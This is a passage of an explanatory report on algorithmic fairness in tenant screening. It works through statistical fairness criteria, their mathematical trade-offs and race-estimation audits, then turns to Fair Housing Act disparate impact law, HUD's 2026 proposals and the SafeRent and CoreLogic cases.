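An impact ratio can be low by chance, so auditors also test whether the gap is statistically significant:

z = difference in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant, and the z in the example is 11.5. A landlord who accepted seven of eight applicants from group A and five of eight from group B would have the same impact ratio but a z of only 1.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Many small landlords will never have enough applicants for anyone to tell whether such a difference is due to chance.

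The impact ratio can also make a large gap in rejections look small. In the national figures from Hepburn and colleagues, a landlord who rejected everyone with an eviction filing in the past year would turn away 6.2 percent of Black renters and 3.4 percent of white renters. But the impact ratio would be 93.8 ÷ 96.6, or 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

The result also depends on which decisions an auditor combines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Across all jobs, Black and white applicants' selection rates were fairly close, with a ratio of 0.90. But about 11 percent of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A tenant screening company's national average could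 similarly hide the effect of one landlord's strict cutoff.

A big practical advantage of equal selection rates is that nobody needs to know who would have been a good tenant to calculate them, so biased eviction records can't distort the calculation. For the same reason, the criterion doesn't account for whether applicants can pay. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the landlord would have to accept 60 of the group B applicants who failed the screening, and 27 of them would break the lease. Fully equal rates would require 200 more acceptances and lead to 90 more broken leases. The broken leases would hurt tenants as well as the landlord, because some tenants would end up with an eviction on their record.

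In June 2026, the Justice Department objected that the employment guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. A landlord who filled apartments by racial quota would face the same objection. A low ratio is therefore better treated as a reason to examine a rule than as proof that the rule is unfair.

### Equal error rates

Rejected applicants who would have kept to the lease have a stronger complaint than those who would have broken it. The next criterion covers only reliable applicants, and requires the landlord to reject the same share of them in each group:

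P(rejected | reliable, A) = P(rejected | reliable, B)

The landlord rejects 55 of the 720 reliable applicants in group A (7.6 percent) and 165 of the 640 in group B (25.8 percent), so a reliable applicant from group B is more than three times as likely to be rejected.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, adds a second condition:

P(accepted | unreliable, A) = P(accepted | unreliable, B)

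The example fails this too. The landlord accepts 35 of the 80 unreliable applicants in group A (43.8 percent) but only 25 of the 160 in group B (15.6 percent). So the test wrongly rejects reliable applicants from group B more often and wrongly accepts unreliable applicants from group A more often. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the same pair of conditions error rate balance.

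Equal false rejection rates most directly address the complaint of someone like Angela Brown, who says she kept her side of the lease and lost an apartment anyway. A tenant can do no more than keep to the lease, so it is hard to justify a system that rejects tenants who do so more often in one group than in another.

To bring group B's false rejection rate down to group A's 7.6 percent, the landlord could accept 211 of the 300 group B applicants who fail the test. The landlord would have to choose them at random, because the test can't distinguish between the people who fail, and about 95 of them would break the lease. Only 83 percent of accepted applicants from group B would then keep the lease, against 95 percent for group A. The landlord would also be using a different rule for each group, which is itself a form of discrimination. The rule still wouldn't satisfy equalized odds, because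 the false acceptance rate in group B would rise to 75 percent.

A landlord could also equalize false rejections by turning away nearly 140 people from group A who had passed, which would help nobody in group B. Both solutions count as equally fair under the formula, so equal error rates are a poor target unless someone also checks that errors are falling.

### Calibration

Calibration requires a score to mean the same chance of success in every group:

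P(reliable | score s, A) = P(reliable | score s, B), for every score s

The test in the example has only two scores, pass and fail. In both groups, an applicant who passes has a 95 percent chance of being reliable and one who fails has a 55 percent chance, so the test is calibrated. A related criterion, predictive parity, requires only that a decision mean the same thing in each group, for example that rejected applicants are equally likely to be unreliable. Calibration guarantees predictive parity when there are only two scores, but it may not when there are many, because one group's rejected applicants could score mostly just below the cutoff and the other's far below it.

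The best argument for calibration comes from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). If the same score meant a higher risk in one group than in another, anyone relying on it would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group, and calibration removes that incentive. For example, a landlord who learned that 90 percent of white applicants with a score of 650 were reliable tenants, compared with 80 percent of Black applicants with that score, might start requiring a 700 from Black applicants.

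However, a calibrated score can still make poor use of the evidence. Suppose that half of the people who fail in each group have a long record of paying rent, but the vendor never collected those records. Of the people with such a record, 90 percent are reliable, compared with 20 percent of the other half. The average is still 55 percent, so the score is still calibrated, even though it gives the same "fail" to people with very different chances of being reliable.

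*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and equal error rates to the applicants. This makes sense in housing, where a landlord wants to know how likely an applicant with a given score is to pay rent, while an applicant who knows she pays her rent wants to know how likely the screening is to classify her correctly.

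The choice of criterion can determine whether a company thinks it has a problem. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who work on or regulate fair lending in the United States. Lenders commonly calculated either impact ratios or the difference between groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. But one institution compared a model's predicted default rates for each racial group with that group's past default rates. It considered the model low risk if the model didn't make the disparity worse.

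The hypothetical test is acceptable by that method because it correctly predicts that 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B will break the lease, but it needs investigating under the four-fifths rule. Several people told Black and colleagues that regulators had never specified which measure to use.

### Why a landlord can't satisfy them all

This conflict became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news outlet ProPublica found that among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, which came from a Florida county, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of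 white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, the first finding follows from the second.

The rental example works the same way. Let b be a group's base rate and s its selection rate. Because the test is calibrated, 95 percent of those who pass and 55 percent of those who fail are reliable, so:

b = 0.95s + 0.55(1 − s)

For each base rate, only one selection rate solves this equation. It is 87.5 percent when b is 90 percent, and 62.5 percent when b is 80 percent. That in turn determines the false rejection rate:

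false rejection rate = 0.55(1 − s) ÷ b

When the base rate b is lower, a larger share of applicants fail and a smaller share are reliable, so a reliable applicant is more likely to fail. If the base rates differ, the false rejection rates can be equal only if the 55 percent is zero, meaning that no reliable applicant fails. For the false acceptance rates to be equal as well, the 95 percent would have to be 100, and the test would never make a mistake.

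Chouldechova's version is more general, because it doesn't require the whole score to be calibrated. Let u be the share of a group that is unreliable, v the share of its rejected applicants who are unreliable, and m the share of its unreliable applicants whom the landlord accepts. Then:

false rejection rate = u/(1 − u) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The first term is 0.11 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If rejected applicants are equally likely to be unreliable in both groups (v is equal) and the landlord misses the same share of unreliable applicants (m is equal), then group B's false rejection rate must be 2.25 times group A's, unless v is 100 percent and no reliable applicant is rejected in either group.

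Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with any number of values. They compared the average scores of reliable people in each group, and of unreliable people in each group. Suppose those averages are x and y, and are the same in groups A and B. A calibrated score's average across a whole group equals the base rate, so:

bx + (1 − b)y = b

This has to hold for both b = 0.9 and b = 0.8. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every reliable applicant scores 100 percent and every unreliable one scores zero. In the example, reliable applicants average 92 percent in group A and 85 percent in group B.

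The theorem also applies to a landlord who reads files by hand and estimates each applicant's chances. No rule can satisfy all the conditions, even approximately, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Under the theorem, the gap between the groups' error rates can't be zero, but better information can make it much smaller. If the vendor in the example bought the missing rent records, the landlord could also accept the half of the failing applicants who had paid their rent. The false rejection rate would fall from 7.6 to 1.4 percent in group A and from 25.8 to 4.7 percent in group B. The impact ratio would rise to 0.87, and about 94 or 95 percent of accepted applicants in each group would still be reliable.

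Where the criteria still conflict, mathematics can't determine which should take priority, and public opinion may not settle it either. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on mortgages, hiring, insurance and prison sentences, but not renting. The trade-offs respondents preferred depended heavily on the context.

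### Fairness to individuals

All the criteria so far compare groups, so a landlord could satisfy any of them while treating one person absurdly. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed that a rule should treat similar people similarly. For any two applicants x and y:

|P(accept x) − P(accept y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The function d measures how different two applicants are in the ways that matter. If d is 0.02, their chances of acceptance can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

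Taken literally, the requirement to treat similar applicants similarly rules out most cutoffs. Two applicants with scores of 599 and 601 are nearly identical, but a landlord with a cutoff of 600 always rejects the first and accepts the second. To comply, the landlord would have to draw lots among applicants near the cutoff, which few landlords would want to do. Raising the deposit slightly as scores fall would follow the spirit of the requirement.

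Screening companies already appeal to a looser version of this idea. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents these companies, says in its *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) that predetermined criteria "applied equally to all applicants" reduce the risk of unequal treatment. It adds that some landlords worry that assessing each applicant's circumstances would depart from a uniform standard.

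The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how similar two tenants are. If d is based on eviction filings, Angela resembles every other tenant with a filing, and a landlord who rejects them all is being consistent. But if d is based on rent paid, she resembles people who have paid for six years, and rejecting her is arbitrary. The criterion is attractive because nearly everyone agrees with it, but they agree only because it doesn't specify which similarities should count.

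Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with where the records came from. A decision is fair to an applicant if she would have had the same chance of acceptance had she belonged to another racial group:

P(accepted, had she been in A | her file) = P(accepted, had she been in B | her file)

This standard requires more than changing the name on an application, as researchers do when they test landlords and language models. Everything that Angela's race affected would have to change too. If she had been white, she might not have rented an apartment with broken heating, or her landlord might have phoned her before filing to evict her. If he would never have filed, rejecting her because of the filing is unfair by this standard, even if the new landlord never learns her race.

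This criterion fits the complaint about biased records best, but it is the hardest to use. Nobody can observe the other version of Angela's life, so an auditor needs a model of how race affects housing, wealth, policing and debt, and another auditor could reasonably choose a different model. The auditor must also decide which of these effects count. If Angela's parents had less to lend her because a bank refused them a mortgage, a strict version of the criterion would require her new landlord to ignore the resulting risk.

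A narrower version is more practical. Lodermeier compares Philadelphia tenants who have the same landlord and rent to estimate one such effect, the landlord's greater readiness to sue minority tenants. An auditor could correct for that effect without imagining how someone's whole life would have been different.

### What the table hides

A real landlord would never see the whole table. He would know that he accepted 700 people from group A and 500 from group B and, after a year or two, that 665 and 475 of them kept to their leases. He would not know that 55 of the people he rejected from group A and 165 from group B would have done the same, because he never rented to them (the selective labels problem). His records would be consistent with a false rejection rate anywhere from 0 to 13 percent in group A and from 0 to 39 percent in group B. Nobody can therefore use ordinary data to check the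 criterion that matters most to reliable applicants.

According to the Consumer Data Industry Association, screening companies often never find out whether the landlord accepted the applicant. Such a company can calculate how many people in each group meet a landlord's criteria, but not how many got an apartment.

The recorded outcomes may also be wrong more often for one group, which is label bias. Suppose the table's "unreliable" applicants are really those who faced an eviction filing, or would have. Suppose also that 80 of the 160 in group B kept to their leases, but had landlords who sued over disputes or mistakes. Ten of the 80 passed the test and 70 failed it. The corrected figures for group B look quite different:

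| Group B | By recorded outcomes | By true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80% | 90% |
| Reliable, among those who pass | 95% | 97% |
| Reliable, among those who fail | 55% | 78% |
| False rejection rate | 25.8% | 32.6% |

Group B's true base rate is now the same as group A's, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies. The test is also not calibrated after all, because applicants who fail it have a 78 percent chance of being reliable in group B and a 55 percent chance in group A. A vendor who had only the eviction filings would wrongly conclude that the unequal rejections were unavoidable. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend a disparity should first have evidence that the true base rates differ, and eviction filings alone can't provide it.

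### When landlords share a vendor

When one landlord wrongly rejects a reliable tenant, the tenant loses an application fee and an apartment. The harm is much greater if all other landlords make the same mistake.

Suppose that each of group B's 640 reliable applicants applies to five landlords. If the landlords' mistakes were independent, the chance of five false rejections would be 0.258⁵, or about 0.1 percent, so probably only one of the 640 would be rejected by all five. If all five landlords buy the same score and use the same cutoff, the same 165 people are rejected every time, compared with 55 in group A. Each landlord's false rejection rate is the same in both situations, so an auditor who looks at one landlord at a time would miss the difference.

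Nobody seems to have measured how often the same tenants are rejected everywhere when landlords share a screening vendor, but Bommasani and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in hiring. Applicants to pymetrics's clients played a set of online games, and the company reused the results for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, pymetrics applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that didn't all use one vendor, and the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what chance would predict.

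Applicants failed repeatedly even though most of the employers used different pymetrics models. Tenant screening is similar because different vendors use the same credit file and court records for an applicant. The CFPB has reported that some renters who tried to correct an error found it again on later reports.

Screening companies reasonably reply that landlords who use the same vendor may still apply different rules. The Consumer Data Industry Association says that each landlord sets its own criteria, often varies them by location, and regularly overrides the initial recommendation. An applicant who fails at a luxury tower may pass at a cheaper building that uses the same company. How much this helps depends on how many landlords change the vendor's default settings, and nobody has published that number.

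In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the deeper objection that when the number of apartments is fixed, a shared score changes who goes without one but not how many people do. If 100 people apply for 90 apartments, ten will go without whether or not the landlords share a score. An applicant rejected by one landlord can still be accepted by another, because once the top applicant takes the first apartment, the runner-up can have the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would be accepted somewhere if landlords used separate scores with a fixed cutoff, but point out that this assumes there are more apartments to fill.

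Their argument works well for a city with a housing shortage, where nearly every apartment finds a tenant. It works less well where landlords would rather leave an apartment empty for a month than accept someone below the cutoff, because landlords using separate scores could then fill more apartments. It also deals mainly with who gets an apartment. People at the bottom of a shared ranking pay for more applications and spend longer in temporary housing, and if the score is wrong about them, applying elsewhere doesn't help much. These burdens are a good reason to give false rejections more weight in housing than a single landlord would.

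### Estimating race for an audit

An auditor who wants to compare groups needs to know each applicant's race, which landlords and screening companies seldom record. The usual solution is to estimate it from surnames and addresses, much as Hepburn and colleagues did for eviction defendants. The most common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses this formula:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of that product over all races

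P(area | race) is the share of all Americans of that race who live in the area. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that 40 percent of people named Brown are Black and 60 percent are white, and that Angela's neighborhood has 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The estimated chance that she is Black is:

(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67 percent

If Angela moves to a wealthier neighborhood that is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 10,000 white Americans, the estimate drops to 14 percent, although she is the same person.

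The auditor can then count Angela as 67 percent Black and 33 percent white, or use a threshold to put her entirely in one group. As part of a settlement with the Justice Department, Meta uses a 50 percent threshold to check whether its system shows housing ads fairly. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that using this threshold could understate disparities.

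Mistakes in these labels mix the groups together. In the example with 800 applicants per group, if an auditor mislabels 20 percent of each group as the other, and the errors are unrelated to who passes, the measured selection rates become 82.5 and 67.5 percent. The auditor's errors alone raise the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.82, so a rule that failed the four-fifths test now passes it.

Errors of about this size do occur. BISG gets the race of 15.1 percent of Florida voters wrong, according to *STRATA* (2025). *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that such errors reduced the measured racial gap in small business loan approvals by 43 percent. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard method on North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. The method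 put the gap between Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when the true gap was 54.6.

Estimating race can also exaggerate a disparity. BISG often labels people of color in wealthy neighborhoods as white. If the Black applicants among them are also the most likely to pass a screening test, counting them as white makes the Black selection rate look lower than it is. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reviews earlier studies of mortgages in which estimated race exaggerated the disparity, as well as studies in which it hid part of one. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

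McCartan and colleagues developed a correction that raised their North Carolina estimate to 48.5 points, much closer to the truth. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. That is reasonable for party registration but doubtful for tenant screening, where companies that match records loosely by name are more likely to attribute a stranger's eviction to someone with a common surname. The safest check would be to ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, keep the answers from whoever makes the decision, and compare the results with the estimates.

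## When the law treats a screening rule as discrimination, and who is liable

The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race. Rejected applicants can prove a violation by showing that someone treated them differently because of race, or that a neutral rule did disproportionate and unjustified harm to their racial group. American courts apply these tests rather than a fairness formula. The federal government is now trying to stop enforcing civil rights laws against neutral rules. Courts have reached different results on whether the company that produced a screening report can be liable, or only the landlord who bought it.

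### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait. If a landlord overlooks eviction filings for white applicants but rejects a Black applicant over hers, that is disparate treatment, even if his written policy lets him reject anyone with a filing. It counts even if he doesn't dislike Black people. Statistical discrimination also counts, so he can't require a higher credit score from Black applicants even if they default more often on average.

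A landlord can usually point to something else in the file, so Angela would need evidence such as an email, a matched tester or a list of white applicants who got an exception.

Disparate impact is an unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The landlord's motive doesn't matter, but there has to be a rule. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, noted in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) that an isolated incident generally supports only a disparate treatment claim. Angela would have a policy to challenge if software rejected everyone with a filing, but not if one leasing agent misread her file. In this respect, automated screening is easier to challenge than a landlord's intuition.

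### The three-step test

HUD's regulations set out a test with three steps, which the Second Circuit applied in February 2026:

1. The applicant must show that a practice caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

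Suppose Angela sues a company that rejects anyone with an eviction filing in the past seven years. In these invented figures, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people applied:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in total | 300 | 200 |
| Earned too little, so would have failed anyway | 180 | 150 |
| Rejected only because of the filing rule | 120 | 50 |

Angela is challenging the filing rule, so only the last row supports her case. It shows a large disparity caused by that rule. If all 300 and all 200 had earned too little, she would lose at this step, even though the company would still reject Black applicants one and a half times as often.

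The company would argue that it wants tenants who pay rent, which is clearly a legitimate aim. It could cite Humphries and colleagues' finding that 90 percent of tenants owed at least a month's rent when their landlord filed for eviction. That finding is a good defense of rejecting people with recent filings, but a weaker defense of rejecting Angela, because no study has tested whether a dismissed filing from six years ago predicts anything about the next tenancy.

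Angela could then propose an alternative, such as counting only cases the landlord won in the past three years. She would have to show that this rule would also protect the company from unpaid rent. The best evidence would be the company's own ledgers, so her case would depend heavily on which records the court ordered the company to hand over.

Since 1988, the Fair Housing Act has exempted conduct against a person because a court has convicted them of illegally making or distributing drugs. A landlord can therefore reject everyone with such a conviction without having to justify any resulting racial disparity. This type of offense had the largest estimated effect in Warren's study of Minnesota tenants. The exemption's text doesn't include arrests or convictions for possession. It also wouldn't protect a landlord who applied the rule only to Black applicants, because he would be rejecting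 them partly for their race.

### Inclusive Communities and its limits

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers neutral practices with a disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. A nonprofit had sued Texas's housing department, arguing that it awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court reasoned that the Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the consequences of an action, not the reasons for it. It also relied on the Act's exemption for landlords who reject drug dealers, which would hardly have been needed if neutral rules could never violate the Act.

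The Court also limited disparate impact claims. A statistical disparity isn't enough, because defendants aren't responsible for disparities they didn't cause. A single decision, such as where to put one building, may not count as a policy. Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The majority worried that without these limits, landlords and governments might adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits, which would raise constitutional problems. But it also thought that disparate impact claims could expose disguised or unconscious prejudice.

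Appeals courts disagree about how much the 2015 decision changed, so Angela's chances could depend on which state she lives in. The opinion refers to a "robust causality requirement", and the Second Circuit lists how different courts have read that phrase. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, thinks the Supreme Court announced a more demanding test than HUD's. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, requires evidence that the challenged policy, and not some other factor, caused the disparity. The Second Circuit doesn't think the phrase created a new rule.

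### The dispute over disparate impact

In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act, including the three steps. HUD adopted the rule in 2013 and replaced it in 2020 with a version meant to reflect *Inclusive Communities*. A federal court blocked the 2020 version before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the original in 2023.

The main reason for the January proposal was an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever groups have different outcomes. HUD added that the case law had changed since 2013, and that courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. It concluded that courts should settle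 the question.

HUD made a broader argument in August 2026, when it proposed removing similar provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibits discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, such as public housing agencies. HUD argues that an agency can be liable for a disparity it never intended and may not know about, so it has to pay for an analysis of its outcomes by race to protect itself. If the analysis shows a gap, the agency has an incentive to treat some racial groups differently until the gap closes, which HUD calls racial balancing. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally forbids this, so HUD says the law seems "to both forbid and require the same conduct". HUD also objects that the racial categories in these analyses are arbitrary.

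Fourteen state attorneys general disagree. In their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, they argue that the law targets rules that harm a group *unnecessarily*, when a less harmful option is available. A landlord with a good reason for a rule can keep it. They also say that examining a rule's effects can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination". For example, a landlord who wanted to keep Black tenants out could choose the screening rule that rejects most of them and say it was about risk. An applicant might be unable to prove his motive, but could show that he had passed over a less harmful rule that protected his rent equally well. The attorneys general add that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed.

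Civil rights groups make similar arguments. In *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and allied organizations urged HUD not to finalize the January proposal. The California Civil Rights Department made the same request in its *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026). According to a coalition letter on the NCLC website, the existing rule makes landlords and lenders use the fairest policy available.

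HUD's worry about racial balancing is reasonable for some of the ways a landlord might respond to a lawsuit. A landlord who accepts extra Black applicants until the selection rates look acceptable is choosing people by race. But a landlord who stops counting dismissed eviction cases applies the same rule to everyone, even if he made the change because of the old rule's racial effect. The three-step test requires only changes that still serve the landlord's legitimate interests, so it doesn't require equal outcomes. The January proposal is therefore wrong to say that HUD's rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed.

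Fear of a lawsuit can still lead landlords to do more than the law requires. A landlord with 12 apartments can't easily pay for a statistician, and he might drop a useful check to avoid the risk. The attorneys general give this problem less attention. Nobody can easily measure how often landlords choose tenants to balance racial numbers or use a score to hide prejudice, since landlords are unlikely to admit to either.

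### What courts and states can still enforce

HUD does not appear to have finalized either proposal by early December 2026. The comment period closed on February 13 for the January proposal and on October 9 for the August one. Other departments have gone further with their own Title VI rules. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) report similar actions by those two departments in June and July.

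HUD's rule also faces a challenge in court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that a trial court upheld the rule in September 2023 and that the losing side appealed. In December 2025, HUD told the appeals court that it intended to reconsider the rule.

Renters can still sue landlords for disparate impact, and could do so even if HUD removed its rule, because the Supreme Court based *Inclusive Communities* on the Fair Housing Act itself. Only Congress or the Court can undo that decision. For this reason, Kelly (2026), a lawyer at Nixon Peabody, which advises housing providers, recommends in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that providers keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. HUD also says its January proposal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations.

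HUD's proposal to delete the three steps from its rule would probably matter, because courts use the rule's wording. The Second Circuit quoted the steps about a month after HUD proposed deleting them. Without a common text, courts would rely on their own precedents, which might differ on points such as who has to prove that an alternative exists.

HUD announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize complaints of intentional discrimination over complaints of disparate impact, according to the National Apartment Association, which represents landlords. A renter who complains to HUD about a neutral rule with a disparate impact can therefore expect less help than before, and may need to find a lawyer.

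Title VI is different because renters can't enforce its disparate impact rules themselves. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, which left federal agencies to enforce the disparate impact rules. If HUD finalizes its August proposal, that enforcement will end for HUD-funded housing programs. A tenant could still sue a housing agency under the Fair Housing Act.

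States can enforce their own laws whatever HUD does, and some of those laws go further than the federal Fair Housing Act. Massachusetts, for example, prohibits discrimination against people who pay with a housing voucher, while the Act doesn't mention vouchers. When the fourteen attorneys general issued their guidance, NFHA (2026) welcomed their promise to keep enforcing both state and federal protections.

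### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women in Massachusetts, sued SafeRent Solutions in May 2022. The facts below come mostly from their complaint, as summarized by the federal judge in the case, Angel Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, and no trial ever tested them.

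Louis had a voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. She applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, which Metropolitan Management Group ran. Metropolitan told her that its screening service had denied her tenancy because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

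Douglas, then 65, had a voucher that paid about 57 percent of her rent. The managers of a different property, Millside at Heritage Park, rejected her over her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. She appealed with the help of a local housing group, and the managers eventually accepted her. Those managers could evidently overrule the score, so Metropolitan may have been describing its own policy when it said it could not do so.

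The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800. SafeRent compares an applicant's score with a minimum the landlord has chosen and returns a recommendation. The landlord can't change the formula and chooses the minimum without knowing how much each item counts toward the score.

The plaintiffs objected that the score included debts unrelated to renting. They argued that a score built largely on credit would be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants, because the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They also objected that the score left out the voucher, which covers over 73 percent of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

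These were reasonable grounds for a lawsuit, but they would not have been enough to win one. A gap in credit scores suggests a gap in SafeRent Scores but doesn't show how large it is. The plaintiffs also acknowledged in their complaint that applicants with higher scores generally did better as tenants. SafeRent could have used that to justify the score, and the plaintiffs would probably have answered that this general pattern doesn't show how well the score works for people with vouchers.

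SafeRent's main defense was that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it. The company argued that it only supplied a report and that the landlord made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The Consumer Data Industry Association, the screening companies' trade body, filed a brief supporting SafeRent. The Justice Department supported the tenants, filing a statement in January 2023 that explained why the Act covers screening companies, according to its *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023).

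On July 26, 2023, Judge Kelley refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims against SafeRent and Metropolitan. She held that SafeRent was subject to the Act and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged disparate impact. Cohen Milstein says the allegation that landlords relied solely on the score was important to the ruling. Judge Kelley also let the state discrimination claims continue but dismissed the claims under the state's consumer protection law.

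SafeRent then settled. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) capped the company's payments at $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for rejected applicants, administrative costs and awards of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas, and up to $1.1 million was for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The agreement covered voucher holders whom landlords in Massachusetts had rejected because of their SafeRent Scores, going back a year further for those who were Black or Hispanic. SafeRent denied any wrongdoing, and Metropolitan was not a party to the agreement. Judge Kelley gave final approval on November 20, 2024.

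The limits on SafeRent's business probably matter more than the settlement money. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) describes a five-year ban on including a SafeRent Score, or a recommendation based on a screening score, in certain reports. Landlords who want a score must first certify that the applicant doesn't currently have a voucher. Press coverage on Cohen Milstein's website says the limits for voucher holders apply nationwide. According to the Cohen Milstein press release, an independent organization acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score SafeRent wants to use after the five years.

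Because Angela has a voucher, SafeRent should not give landlords a score for her until about the end of 2029. They can still get her credit file and court records. As Bloomberg Law quotes it, the ban covers recommendations based on a *score*, so it may not stop software from declining her under a fixed rule about eviction filings. The ban also does little for Black renters without vouchers, whom SafeRent can score as before.

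### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

Six days before the SafeRent ruling, another federal court decided that the same company was not liable over a different product, the criminal record filter CrimSAFE, which it sold under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The Second Circuit describes the product and the facts in detail.

CrimSAFE searches records from more than 800 jurisdictions. CoreLogic sorts them into crimes against property, people and society, with further subcategories. The landlord then chooses:

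- which types of offense count
- whether a charge is enough or only a conviction counts, and whether it must be a felony
- how old the record can be, up to 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge

If a record meets these criteria, the report says so. The landlord also decides which of its staff can see the details.

Carmen Arroyo lived in an apartment building in Windham, Connecticut, that WinnResidential managed. Her son Mikhail suffered a severe brain injury in a 2015 accident. In April 2016, she asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment so that he could live with her. WinnResidential screened Mikhail with CrimSAFE, which returned "Record(s) Found", and the company rejected him. The property manager could tell Carmen only that he had failed the screening. WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE to hide the details from on-site staff because it worried that their leasing commissions might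 influence their decisions.

Carmen didn't find out until December that the record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was still pending, so no court had found Mikhail guilty. In April 2017, she learned that Pennsylvania had withdrawn it. She had also filed a complaint with her state's human rights commission, which held a hearing in June 2017. Ten days later, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, nearly 14 months after rejecting him. Carmen later settled with WinnResidential.

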